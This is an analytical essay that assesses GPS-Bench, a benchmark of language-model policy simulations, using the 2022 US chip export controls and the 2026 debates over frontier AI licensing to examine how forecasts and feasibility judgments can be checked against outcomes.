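Le and colleagues built the benchmark because people usually judge policy simulations by whether they look plausible. They cite *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), a review of 35 studies in which language models played interacting people or institutions. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks. In some, people or other language models judged whether the behaviour was believable. In others, the researchers argued that the results resembled familiar social patterns. Most of the 35 studies ran their simulation only once.

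Believability is a weak test because language models are good at writing believable text. Larooij and Törnberg found that closer comparisons with real data often exposed differences that casual readers had missed. For example, simulated social media users wrote longer and more polite messages than real people, and simulated Reddit users conformed more.

In a similar case from GPS-Bench, agents playing Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed working with the other in a simulation of a US federal programme that gives researchers access to computing power. Both companies did contribute to the real programme, Nvidia committing $30 million and Microsoft $20 million, but they made their commitments separately and the record shows no deal between them. A reader could easily have found the simulated partnership convincing, but Le and colleagues could spot the error because they had the record of what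 happened.

Their case for comparing simulations with the record is therefore strong, although a good score doesn't show that a simulation models the causes correctly. The jurisdiction rule scored 0.86 without representing any legislator, company or voter. An official considering a policy unlike any in the record needs to know whether the simulation has those causes right. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) criticises researchers for treating believable agents as evidence that a whole simulation can explore unfamiliar situations.

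Le and colleagues argue that simulated actors are still useful because they reveal mechanisms, such as who lobbies whom and which coalitions form. But they don't score those mechanisms in their main results, so for now this argument rests largely on plausibility too. In an appendix, they do test whether models can predict what actors do in response to a bill, using 2,466 pairs of bills and actors and 15 possible actions, such as lobbying or suing. The best F1 was 0.25, compared with 0.12 for predicting that every actor complies. An official who reads in a simulation that insurers will sue should ask some insurers whether they would.

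## The 2022 US chip export controls: forecasting what a policy will do

GPS-Bench scores whether a measure passes and whom it helps or harms. An official deciding whether to adopt a measure also needs to know whether it will achieve its purpose. Le and colleagues use the American chip export controls of 7 October 2022 as their running example. Their simulator predicts how a policy will affect outcomes such as trade and competition, but the benchmark doesn't score those predictions. Even now, more than four years after the controls took effect, such predictions about them would be hard to score.

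### What the rules restricted

AI developers train and run large models on specialised chips, most of them designed by American companies such as Nvidia. The controls required a licence to sell the most powerful of these chips to anyone in China, and officials told sellers to expect a refusal. A chip needed a licence if it could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Because of the data-exchange condition, the controls covered chips built for data centres but not those in games consoles.

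The government also tried to stop China from making such chips itself. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the rules restricted supplies to Chinese factories making processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (smaller numbers mean more advanced processes). They also restricted parts for chipmaking machines and required Americans to get a licence before helping advanced Chinese factories.

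All of this had taken effect by 21 October. The public had 60 days from the rules' formal publication to comment, so most of the comment period came after the rules were in force.

### Predictions from 2022

The official goal was too vague to check. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) reported that the bureau wanted to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", a phrase from the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. Almost any lead would fit that goal, because nobody knows how large a lead was possible.

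Sheehan (2022) made a more specific forecast on 27 October in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*. He expected a "truly devastating impact" within one to three years on China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them. Four to ten years out, he expected the effects to remain deep, but thought China would probably find other suppliers, mainly foreign companies that had removed American parts from their products. Something similar had happened when Washington restricted satellite exports, and the American share of that market fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% a decade later. He called the outcome over the next decade deeply uncertain. His four-to-ten-year period began in October 2026 and runs until October 2032.

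Critics of the chip ban thought it would eventually help China. Chinese chip designers could not afford to catch up with Nvidia because they could not win customers from it, and a ban would give them those customers. CSIS accepted this reasoning but argued that the restrictions on design software, equipment and parts would stop the designers from getting advanced chips made. Who was right therefore depended on how quickly China could replace American technology, which takes many years to find out.

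A later article, CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, warned that losing American chips could jeopardize China's future as an AI superpower. This may be true, but the word "could" means that no outcome would refute it.

### The evidence in 2026

China has much less computing power than the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres. They used the size and number of cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then worked out from Huawei's sales which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the data centre had the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2. The 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to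 141,000, and even the upper end is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia to the controls. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia.

China's best models are much closer to the frontier than its data centres are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago a proprietary model first matched the score of the best open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it was released, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Using a different index, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four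 months since January 2026.

Chinese companies are also starting to rely on Chinese chips, as the critics predicted. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, already handles substantial customer traffic for one of its models on Huawei's Ascend 950. This is evidence only about running a finished model, not training one. An earlier SemiAnalysis article reported that DeepSeek still ran most of its traffic on Western hardware, and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model.

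Chinese manufacturing has advanced too. In 2022 China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, had only just reached mass production at 14 nanometres, and CSIS described the controls as an attempt to push it back to less advanced technology. Epoch AI now places Huawei at 5 to 7 nanometres but describes it as stuck there, so the controls may have failed to push China backwards but still kept it well behind.

### Why this doesn't settle the argument

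Nobody can observe how China's AI models would have developed without the controls. The controls may have caused the whole 93-day gap, if China's best model would otherwise have been level with the American ones, or none of it, if the gap would have been the same anyway. They may even have narrowed the gap by forcing Chinese engineers to use their chips more efficiently. The comparison method in most Project APE papers doesn't work here, because there is no similar country that the controls didn't affect.

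American open-weight models also lag the frontier, which is a reason not to attribute the 93 days to the controls. Raschka found that the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, even though Amazon can buy any chip it wants. The lag evidently depends on much more than access to chips.

The policy also kept changing. Nvidia soon designed a chip for China, the A800, that transferred data slowly enough to stay under the 2022 threshold. Washington updated the rules in October 2023, and The Wire China discusses that update and the policy's shortcomings. Washington later let Nvidia resume some sales, and SemiAnalysis reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called this necessary to restart Chinese shipments of key materials. A forecast made about the controls in October 2022 therefore concerned rules that lasted roughly a year in their original form.

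Stockpiling and evasion also make the effects harder to see. CSIS noted in 2022 that China was buying far more chipmaking equipment than it needed, which would delay any shortage. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes three other ways in which Chinese companies kept up: smuggling Nvidia chips, renting Nvidia chips in nearby countries, and training on the outputs of American models. He reports that the US government and the American AI companies moved to block all three in November 2026.

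ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report citing the South China Morning Post, puts the computing power that China rents remotely from foreign data centres at about a million H100 chips this year and projects 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This year's figure is about 12 times the capacity of the site that Cottier and Bye studied. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses computing power unless it requires something like banks' identity checks on customers.

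Finally, people mean different things by "slowing China down". CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* treats the controls as being about advanced AI rather than semiconductors, so a thriving Chinese chip industry would not by itself count as failure. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year while the United States kept its advantage in total computing power. Whether that was right depends partly on whether being a few months behind counts as matching. The bureau justified the controls mainly by citing China's military use of chips, and none of the figures above measures what the Chinese armed forces can do.

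### Rewriting a vague prediction

The Kent Clark Center polled economists on whether the controls would contribute substantially to keeping the United States technologically dominant in semiconductors over the next ten years. The statement has a time limit but no measure of dominance, so two economists could agree with it while expecting different things. A checkable version, with an invented probability, might read:

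> If the United States licenses fewer than 100,000 AI chips above the October 2022 thresholds for sale to China between 2027 and 2029, there is an 80% chance that Epoch AI's estimates on 30 June 2030 will show that the AI chips Huawei sold in 2029 had less than 10% of the total computing power of those Nvidia sold that year.

The forecast now has a condition, a measure and a date. A researcher could check it in an afternoon if Epoch AI still publishes its estimates, and the forecaster should name a substitute source in case it stops. The forecast is narrower than the original, because Huawei is only one company and dominance in chipmaking equipment may matter more. An office would need several such forecasts to cover what the economists meant.

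It can be easy to see when a precise forecast has failed. In *Prediction*, Dborin extrapolated the shrinking gap between open and closed models and predicted that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka put the gap at 93 days. Raschka used a different index, so his estimate doesn't formally resolve the prediction, but it took only minutes to see that it had probably failed.

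### Only one branch happens

Even the rewritten forecast doesn't give the effect of the controls unless the forecaster also says what would happen if the United States sold the chips freely. Suppose two analysts give these chances that Huawei stays below 10%.

| | Controls stay | Controls lifted | Implied effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Analyst A | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Analyst B | 80% | 80% | 0 |

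Analyst A thinks the controls matter a great deal, and Analyst B thinks they are pointless. If the controls stay, both get the same score, whatever Huawei does. Their advice depends on their forecasts of what would happen without the controls, which nobody will be able to observe.

The Council on Foreign Relations, for example, predicted that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Even if the sales don't happen, researchers can check part of this forecast by waiting to see how many chips China makes. The Council also predicted that the sales would help Chinese companies close the gap with American models. Researchers can't check that unless the sales happen, and even then they won't see how those companies would have done without the chips.

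Conditional forecasts can mislead even when they are perfectly calibrated. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a breakthrough at Huawei. Huawei has a 10% chance of staying below the threshold with a breakthrough and a 90% chance without one, whether or not Washington keeps the controls, so the controls have no effect. Suppose also that Washington drops the controls 75% of the time after a breakthrough, because they then seem futile, and 25% of the time otherwise.

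A forecaster who knew all this would correctly give an 84% chance that Huawei stays below the threshold if the controls stay in place, and a 56% chance if Washington lifts them. An official who subtracted one from the other would conclude that the controls raise the chance by 28 percentage points. But the difference arises only because Washington is more likely to keep the controls if Huawei is struggling.

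The forecaster can reduce this problem by specifying why the policy changes. "If Washington lifts the controls in a trade deal over raw materials" is better than "if Washington lifts the controls", since such a deal has less to do with Huawei's progress. Nobody could test the answer if no such deal happened.

### AI forecasters and human forecasters

AI systems now compete with the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI models have probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. In summer 2025, a system from the British start-up Mantic used much weaker models than today's and came eighth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament. Superforecasters tend to beat ordinary experts, so a leading AI system may well be better at such questions than the official who would otherwise answer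 them.

Models may get part of their ForecastBench scores by copying prediction market odds. A forecast copied from a good market is still useful to an official, but prediction markets don't cover most effects of a proposed law.

Fewer tests measure how well AI predicts effects. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models sometimes predicted the results of experiments better than human forecasters did. This is encouraging because experiments measure effects directly. But such experiments usually compare people's short-term responses, and nobody can run a randomized experiment on export controls against China, because no comparable country could serve as a control.

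Barnett and colleagues' method produces estimated effects that readers could easily mistake for tested ones. They started with short stories about harms from AI, set about five years in the future. A language model rewrote each story as if a set of policies were in force. Another model, adjusted to match ordinary people's ratings, scored how much less severe and widespread the harm had become. For political manipulation, they had 31 possible measures, which can be combined in more than two billion ways, so they used a search algorithm to find promising sets.

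They state that the scores reflect perceived rather than actual harm reduction, and recommend the method only for choosing which policies to study further. An official who saw only the ranking could easily mistake it for a forecast of which policies would work. Applied to the chip controls in 2022, the method would have shown whether people were convinced by a story about a weakened Chinese AI industry.

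### From months to years

Much less is known about the accuracy of multi-year forecasts, especially those made by AI. ForecastBench began in 2024, so it can't yet have scored a three-year forecast.

Human forecasters have a longer record, but it is not impressive. From the 1980s onwards, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. He reported in 2005 that on average they did worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. He later wrote that their accuracy had declined towards chance about five years out. Many policies, including the chip controls, are supposed to work over a longer period.

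A later study by Tetlock and colleagues, which examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead, had slightly more encouraging results. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on subjects where specialists had no advantage at short range. So skill at forecasting months ahead is some evidence of skill at forecasting years ahead, at least on the same subject. If an AI system can't predict next quarter's chip sales, there is little reason to trust its forecast of chip sales in 2031.

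But good short-range scores can come from habits that fail at long range. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that Washington changes a rule. A forecaster who always predicts no change will be right 98% of the time on monthly questions. Over five years, the rule has a 30% chance of surviving unchanged, so the same habit makes her wrong 70% of the time. A test of monthly questions would not distinguish her from someone who understood trade politics.

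Recent information also helps mainly with short-range forecasts, which probably explains Zhang and Stadie's results. Last week's news about chip licences helps a model predict next month's licensing news, but is of little use for predicting what will happen in 2031.

Forecasts of a policy's effects also tend to depend on several conditions all holding. The controls would keep China well behind only if Washington enforced them, Chinese companies could not rent enough chips abroad, Huawei could not replace American technology, and models continued to need huge amounts of computing power. Even if each condition had a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, there would be only a 66% chance that all four held. A forecaster can judge each condition well and still be too confident in the result, especially if she tells a convincing story about it.

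None of this is a reason to prefer human experts. If neither they nor an AI system can forecast five years ahead more accurately than a simple trend, an office gains little accuracy by paying for the more expensive forecast. It would do better to spend the money on watching what happens, and to write a policy it can change when the forecast turns out wrong.

### Learning sooner

An office can break a question that will take a long time to resolve into questions that resolve sooner. Foretell, a forecasting project at Georgetown University's research centre CSET, connected forecasts of near-term events with larger questions about technological competition between the United States and China. For the chip controls, useful indicators might include the number of advanced memory chips Chinese factories produce, the price of a smuggled Nvidia chip, and the share of DeepSeek's traffic that runs on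 Huawei hardware.

Even a forecast of a simple number can take a while to resolve. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd-forecasting question *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports* (2021) asked about semiconductor chips imported in 2022. It opened in April 2021, drew 620 forecasts from 70 people, and resolved in late August 2023, almost eight months after 2022 ended.

Such an indicator can also be hard to interpret. A fall in Chinese chip imports could mean that the controls were working, or that China no longer needed foreign chips. Before seeing the figure, the office should write down what it would conclude from each possible result. If it would count both a rise and a fall as success, the indicator can't test whether the controls worked.

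The date of a forecast matters too. The RAND Forecasting Initiative shows that, on another question in the archive, the crowd gave a 71% probability to the correct range. But that was the final forecast, made at the end of December 2022 on a question that opened in April 2021. A decision-maker would care more about the forecast from the first month, when there was still time to act on it.

An office that uses AI for forecasts should therefore register them before the outcome is known. It can save the model's name and version, the prompt, the documents given to the model, the date, the probabilities for both branches and the rule for judging the forecast. This takes perhaps an hour. Without such a record, people will later remember the forecast that came true. The record also has to remain available after the project that produced it ends. Foretell became part of a larger programme in January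 2022, and the RAND initiative has since closed, though its archive is still online.

Epoch AI has published a projection that suits this approach. It estimates that Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028 even if it smuggled in ten times more usable high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, than it could get from Chinese suppliers. Researchers will probably never observe that much smuggling, but in 2029 they can check the projection's underlying estimates of how much memory China makes and how much computing each company gets from a gigabyte of it.

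### Comparing official predictions with outcomes

Governments already publish many predictions of what their policies will do in impact assessments, which estimate a proposal's costs and benefits. Some governments also review the policy a few years later. Comparing the assessments with the reviews would show which kinds of estimate tend to be wrong, and in which direction.

In 2000, Winston Harrington and colleagues compared the predicted and actual costs of more than two dozen US environmental and workplace safety rules. Regulators had overestimated the total cost more often than they had underestimated it. One common reason was that the rules had reduced pollution by less than expected, so the estimates of their benefits were probably too high as well. An analyst who checked only the costs might have wrongly concluded that these rules had done better than predicted.

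Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that examines the government's impact assessments, has tried using AI (Regulatory Policy Committee, 2025). It found the tools good at taking minutes, writing first drafts of routine documents, and finding relevant passages in hundreds of its past opinions. They could also check whether an assessment had followed the Treasury's official method, but they could not identify an assessment's critical weaknesses or judge whether its assumptions were defensible in the circumstances.

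The main difficulty was deciding how critical the tool should be. With a harsh prompt it objected to everything, and with a lenient one it missed real gaps. The committee wrote this in December 2025, and today's models are considerably stronger, so some of these failures may no longer occur. The committee added "at least for now" to its conclusion that people were still needed.

The committee is considering training a model on its past opinions, but wonders whether this would improve the analysis or just reproduce its style more convincingly. The opinions also record only what the committee thought of an estimate, not whether the estimate came true, so a model trained on them would learn which assumptions the committee tends to accept, including any that later proved wrong.

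Later reviews would be better material. The committee could take 50 old assessments whose main predictions somebody has since checked, give the AI tool only the original documents, and find the setting at which it flags the assumptions that failed without flagging most of the sound ones. The outcomes would have to be obscure enough to be absent from the model's training data. If collecting the outcomes takes two days per assessment, the exercise would take about 100 working days and cost about 40,000 dollars at 50 dollars an hour.

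The committee's more ambitious idea is to let departments get AI feedback on an assessment before they submit it. This could catch basic mistakes while they are easy to fix, but the committee worries that officials would learn to write whatever the tool scores highly. The committee could check for this by continuing to compare a sample of predictions with outcomes, to see whether the tool's scores rise while the predictions stay as inaccurate as before.

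## Licensing of frontier AI models: judging what is politically feasible

A government can compare predictions with outcomes only for policies it adopts. It drops many proposals early because somebody judges that they could never pass. One such proposal is to license frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers would need the government's permission before training or releasing such a model.

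An appendix to GPS-Bench describes an earlier system in which Le and colleagues had language models estimate whether AI measures would become law. The system gave a frontier licence an 8% chance. The researchers have since replaced it and no longer present its adoption results as current claims, but the estimate comes with its workings, which few feasibility judgments do.

### How the feasibility score works

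Language models play politicians, voters, AI companies, national security agencies and research labs. Each of these simulated stakeholders judges a measure by a weighted sum:

value = α × re-election + β × party success + γ × economy + δ × national security + ε × AI safety

The weights differ between stakeholders, and the weight on AI safety is usually not the largest. Each stakeholder reports a stance from −2 to +2 and how much it currently cares about AI. Another model plays the government, weights these answers by electoral power, and estimates the chance of adoption.

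Le and colleagues then multiply that chance by a hand-assigned rating of how well the measure would work (0.8 for high, 0.5 for medium and 0.2 for low).

| Measure | Chance of adoption | Effectiveness | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ban on AI voices in robocalls | 0.82 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| Disclosure of deepfakes in elections | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Voluntary company commitments | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
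| Frontier licence | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.06 |

The licence has the highest effectiveness rating and the lowest score, entirely because the system expects it to fail.

The 8% figure applies when AI is a niche political issue. It rises to 82% after a simulated attack on the power grid and to 72% when voters blame AI for high unemployment. A sample policy brief in the same appendix gives a figure of 4% for the licence. In another exercise, frontier safety controls stayed hard to pass even after a cyber incident, which is difficult to reconcile with the 82%. The researchers say the ordering of the measures and the shifts between scenarios matter more than the absolute values, so an official who quoted only the 8% would be misusing it.

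The adoption estimates were tested on 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025, described without hints about the outcome. The system got 37 right, or 77%. Its accuracy was 95% on cases where the political incentives were clear and 66% on hard ones, which works out to 18 of 19 and 19 of 29.

The marking was generous because any prediction between 25% and 75% counted as correct if a measure was still pending or had passed only in part. This applied to six of the 28 cases listed in the appendix, and the system got credit for four. One was a bill that only one chamber had approved. The system gave it a 72% chance, which counts as correct whether or not the bill eventually passes.

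The language model may also have recognised famous decisions. To test for this, the researchers invented eight cases, each with a fictional jurisdiction and measure and a built-in correct answer, and reversed the decisive incentive in five real cases. The system gave the expected answer in all 13, which makes memory a less likely explanation for its record. But the researchers based the expected answers on their own theory of politics, so these tests can't show whether the theory is right.

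### From licensing proposals to SB 53

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a legislative framework that included licensing by an independent body. Congress did not enact it.

California's legislature passed a weaker measure, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols and be able to shut their models down, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them. They would not have needed the state's permission to release a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

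The 48 test cases include a bill on safety testing and liability in a state that hosts the AI industry, evidently SB 1047. The system gave it a 35% chance. Elsewhere in the appendix, Le and colleagues mention "the vetoed frontier-license bill". If they mean SB 1047, they are calling it a license bill although it did not require a license.

### June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities, and the White House began work on an executive order. The Washington Times (2026) reported that President Trump postponed a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start. An earlier draft had proposed that the government screen AI products before release, on terms it described as voluntary.

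Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are powerful enough for the framework to cover. Under section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers.

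Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, to direct Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic complied by taking both models offline, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review.

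On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch in early July.

### Was the low score wrong?

Several commentators thought that the United States now had a licensing system. Lee (2026) drew that conclusion in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* after the government had restricted OpenAI as well as Anthropic, because the Anthropic case alone might have been special treatment. Adam Conner argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that no single step created a licensing regime but that the steps together amounted to one. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many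 Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), uses the same label, but it is not independent support because Conner wrote both articles.

Other accounts of the same events fit the word "licensing" less well. Axios' *AI+ Government* called them case-by-case interventions without clear rules. A licensing system normally has rules and forbids an activity until somebody gets permission. In June, developers could release a model unless the government stepped in. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted the word but called the result the worst version of licensing, because the government acted arbitrarily and after the fact.

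Whether 8% was too low therefore depends on the definition.

| What counts as a frontier licence | Did the United States have one in summer 2026? |
|---|---|
| A statute that forbids training or release without a permit | No |
| A published executive rule with the same effect | No, and the June order disclaims one |
| Developers waiting for government approval before a broad release | Yes, in OpenAI's case |
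| The government forcing a released model off the market | Yes, for two models over 18 days |

An even looser definition would put the first licence before Trump took office. Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* described the Biden administration's Framework for AI Diffusion, a set of export rules issued in January 2025, as a global licensing regime for closed AI models. The Trump administration moved to rescind it that May.

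The system scored a 2028 scenario about a licence to train frontier models. Strictly, it's too early to judge the score, because 2028 is still to come and the June restrictions applied to using and releasing models. On a looser reading, the system missed something that happened within months. But the restrictions came by a route that the system rates highly. In its 48 test cases, it gave an executive directive on AI under existing authority an 82% chance and a comprehensive federal AI law 12%. Whether a licence was feasible depended mostly on who would impose it, but the system scored it without specifying this.

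A single adoption could not refute an estimate of 8% either, because events with that probability happen about one time in 12. If a rival forecaster had said 40%, adoption would favour her estimate by five to one, which is decent evidence but not proof.

People also had trouble with this question. On 8 June, J. Benton Heath wrote in Just Security that the courts would immediately frustrate any permit process without plausible statutory backing. Four days later the Commerce Department acted under export-control powers, Anthropic complied, and the restrictions ended later that month. Heath's claim may still be right, because export-control law may count as plausible backing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) takes the opposite view. Its author had argued in early June that the order really set up involuntary licensing, and he wrote on 26 June that events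 had proven this correct. He deserves some credit for expecting compulsion from an order that disclaimed it, but he was judging his own forecast by his own definition.

### What "feasible" means

In *Political Feasibility and Policy Analysis* (1972), Arnold Meltsner urged policy analysts to study politics as carefully as they studied costs, by mapping the people involved, their motives and beliefs, the resources each can use, and the places where decisions get made. The simulated stakeholders cover the first three fairly well. If the 8% figure was wrong, the error was in the fourth, because the decision in June belonged to the Commerce Department rather than Congress.

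Giandomenico Majone's *On the Notion of Political Feasibility* (1975) analyses feasibility in terms of constraints. A policy is feasible if it can be carried out with the available political resources, distributes gains and losses in a way people will accept, and fits the rules of the relevant institutions. An analyst who uses this definition has to name the constraint that blocks licensing, which makes her judgment easier to check. If she says that Congress won't pass a licensing law, a colleague can ask whether the government needs a new law to require licences.

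In *Political Feasibility: A Conceptual Exploration* (2012), Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith separate whether a goal is possible at all from how feasible it is. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, rule some goals out completely. Soft constraints, such as economic conditions, institutions and culture, only make success more or less likely. Among the goals that hard constraints allow, a goal is more feasible the more likely an agent is to achieve it if the agent tries.

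The condition "if the agent tries" matters because the 8% is an estimate of something else, the chance that a measure gets adopted at all:

chance of adoption = chance that somebody seriously tries × chance of success if they try

Suppose there is a 10% chance that anyone seriously tries to pass a licensing requirement, and an 80% chance of success if they do. The chance of adoption is then 8%. It is also 8% if an attempt is 80% likely and would have a 10% chance of success. The feasibility score would be the same in both cases, but a senator who favours licensing should introduce a bill right away in the first case and should probably spend her time on something else in the second.

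However, legislators may be unlikely to try for reasons other than a lack of will. If every senator would lose her seat for sponsoring a licensing bill, calling licensing feasible because it would succeed "if they tried" would mislead an official who has to work with those senators.

### Why the answer may never arrive

If nobody tries to pass a licensing requirement, waiting won't reveal how likely it was to pass. An evaluator could look at how often similar bills passed, but sponsors tend to introduce bills when they expect to win, so that rate will probably overstate the chances of proposals that nobody introduced.

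A failed attempt is also hard to interpret. SB 1047 passed both chambers of California's legislature, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. People who think strong state rules were infeasible can cite the veto, while those who disagree can cite the votes and argue that a different governor, or Newsom after a serious incident, would have signed. SB 53 shows that California would accept a law on frontier models, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. Newsom may have signed it only because it was weaker, or partly because the fight over SB 1047 had made such a law more acceptable, and we can't know what would have happened without that fight.

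A published judgment can also change the outcome. Suppose an AI system gives 100 proposals an 8% chance each, although 40 would pass if somebody pushed for them. Sponsors read the scores and give up on all 100. None passes, so the system would look slightly too optimistic in a calibration test, even though it greatly underestimated how many could have passed if somebody had pushed for them.

This is more likely if many offices consult the same system, because a senator who seeks a second opinion may get the same model's answer. Le and colleagues write that their system steers "scarce political effort" towards rules that can pass and reduce harm. If it worked as intended, it would draw effort away from licensing and so make its low estimate of licensing's chances more accurate.

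A high score might also make a proposal less likely to pass, by alarming the companies it would bind and bringing their lobbyists to Washington. Nobody seems to have measured how AI-produced feasibility scores affect what legislators attempt, but a legislature's research service could do so. It would score 200 proposals, show the scores for a random half to the members considering them, and seal the rest. If members introduced far fewer low-scoring proposals when they saw the scores than when they didn't, the scores were discouraging attempts. The sealed scores would also give a fairer test of accuracy, because they could not have influenced the outcome.

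### The parts that can be checked

Although "feasible" may be vague, the facts behind a judgment of feasibility are specific, so an office can ask an AI system for those facts instead of a verdict and check each one.

| Component | How to check it | Rough hours |
|---|---|---:|
| Votes | Call legislators' offices and compare their answers with the system's count | 40 |
| Public support | Read the wording and dates of the polls | 4 |
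| Stated positions | Compare each quotation with the original statement | 8 |
| Legal authority | Have a lawyer list who could act without a new law | 20 |

At $50 an hour, and $150 an hour for the lawyer, this costs about $5,600. Most of it is checking that the cited sources exist and support the claims, which AI systems and junior staff can do well.

Much of the prediction may depend on these facts. In a second test, Le and colleagues rated 11 real measures on how much the public worries about the problem, based on polls, and how much the measure would cost the industry. The three that combined high concern with low or medium cost all passed. Of five costly measures with less public concern, four failed. The two ratings therefore sorted seven of these eight cases correctly without any simulated politicians. But eight cases are very few, and the researchers rated the costs after the outcomes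 were known.

The main adoption test gives a rough idea of what such facts leave unexplained. The system was wrong about one of the 19 cases with clear incentives and ten of the 29 hard ones. The researchers say that many of its mistakes were surprising first adoptions, such as the first state law against AI discrimination, and that expert observers also found these hard to predict. Officials most want advice about new kinds of rules, because for familiar ones they can look up how similar bills did.

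The events of June 2026 are a useful test of the reply. An office that checked every component on 8 June would have found that Congress had no majority ready to pass a licence and that the president had signed an order disclaiming one. Both facts would have been correct and properly sourced. Together they would have suggested that compulsory controls on releases were very unlikely, but the Commerce Department imposed such controls four days later.

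The legal check would have come closest to giving a warning. A lawyer who read section 5 and asked which agencies already had relevant powers could have found the export controls, but could not have known that officials would use them. A small group of people made that decision, possibly after 8 June, and no poll or vote count would have revealed it.

The checkable parts of a feasibility judgment are useful, but they leave out factors that can decide the outcome. An office could estimate how much those factors matter by taking 100 past proposals and predicting the outcome of each from the votes, polls, positions and legal powers recorded six months before the decision. It would then add an expert's or an AI system's overall judgment and see whether the predictions improved. If they did, the judgment contributed insight beyond the listed facts; if not, the office could save money by relying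 on the facts alone. The test would still cover only proposals that somebody had tried to pass.

The remainder may soon be tested again. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft bill, first reported by Reuters, that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The next day, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. A power to block releases is not quite licensing, because developers could release a model unless the government objected. Forecasters should decide now whether to count it as licensing.

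### What could pass and what should

A feasibility score can turn from a prediction of what will pass into a recommendation of what officials should do. In the table above, voluntary commitments score 0.17 and a frontier licence 0.06, although the researchers class such commitments as toothless. The ranking depends on the effectiveness scale, which allows the best measure to be only four times as good as the worst. An official who thought a licence would do more than about 11 times as much good as voluntary commitments should prefer the licence, even with an 8% chance of passing. Someone worried about a catastrophe might well think so. Someone who expects licences to protect large companies from competition might give the licence a negative value, and would then be glad that it is unlikely to pass.

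Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that a failed attempt has no effect. A failed bill can reduce its sponsor's credibility, or it can lead to a later bill that passes, as SB 1047 may have done.

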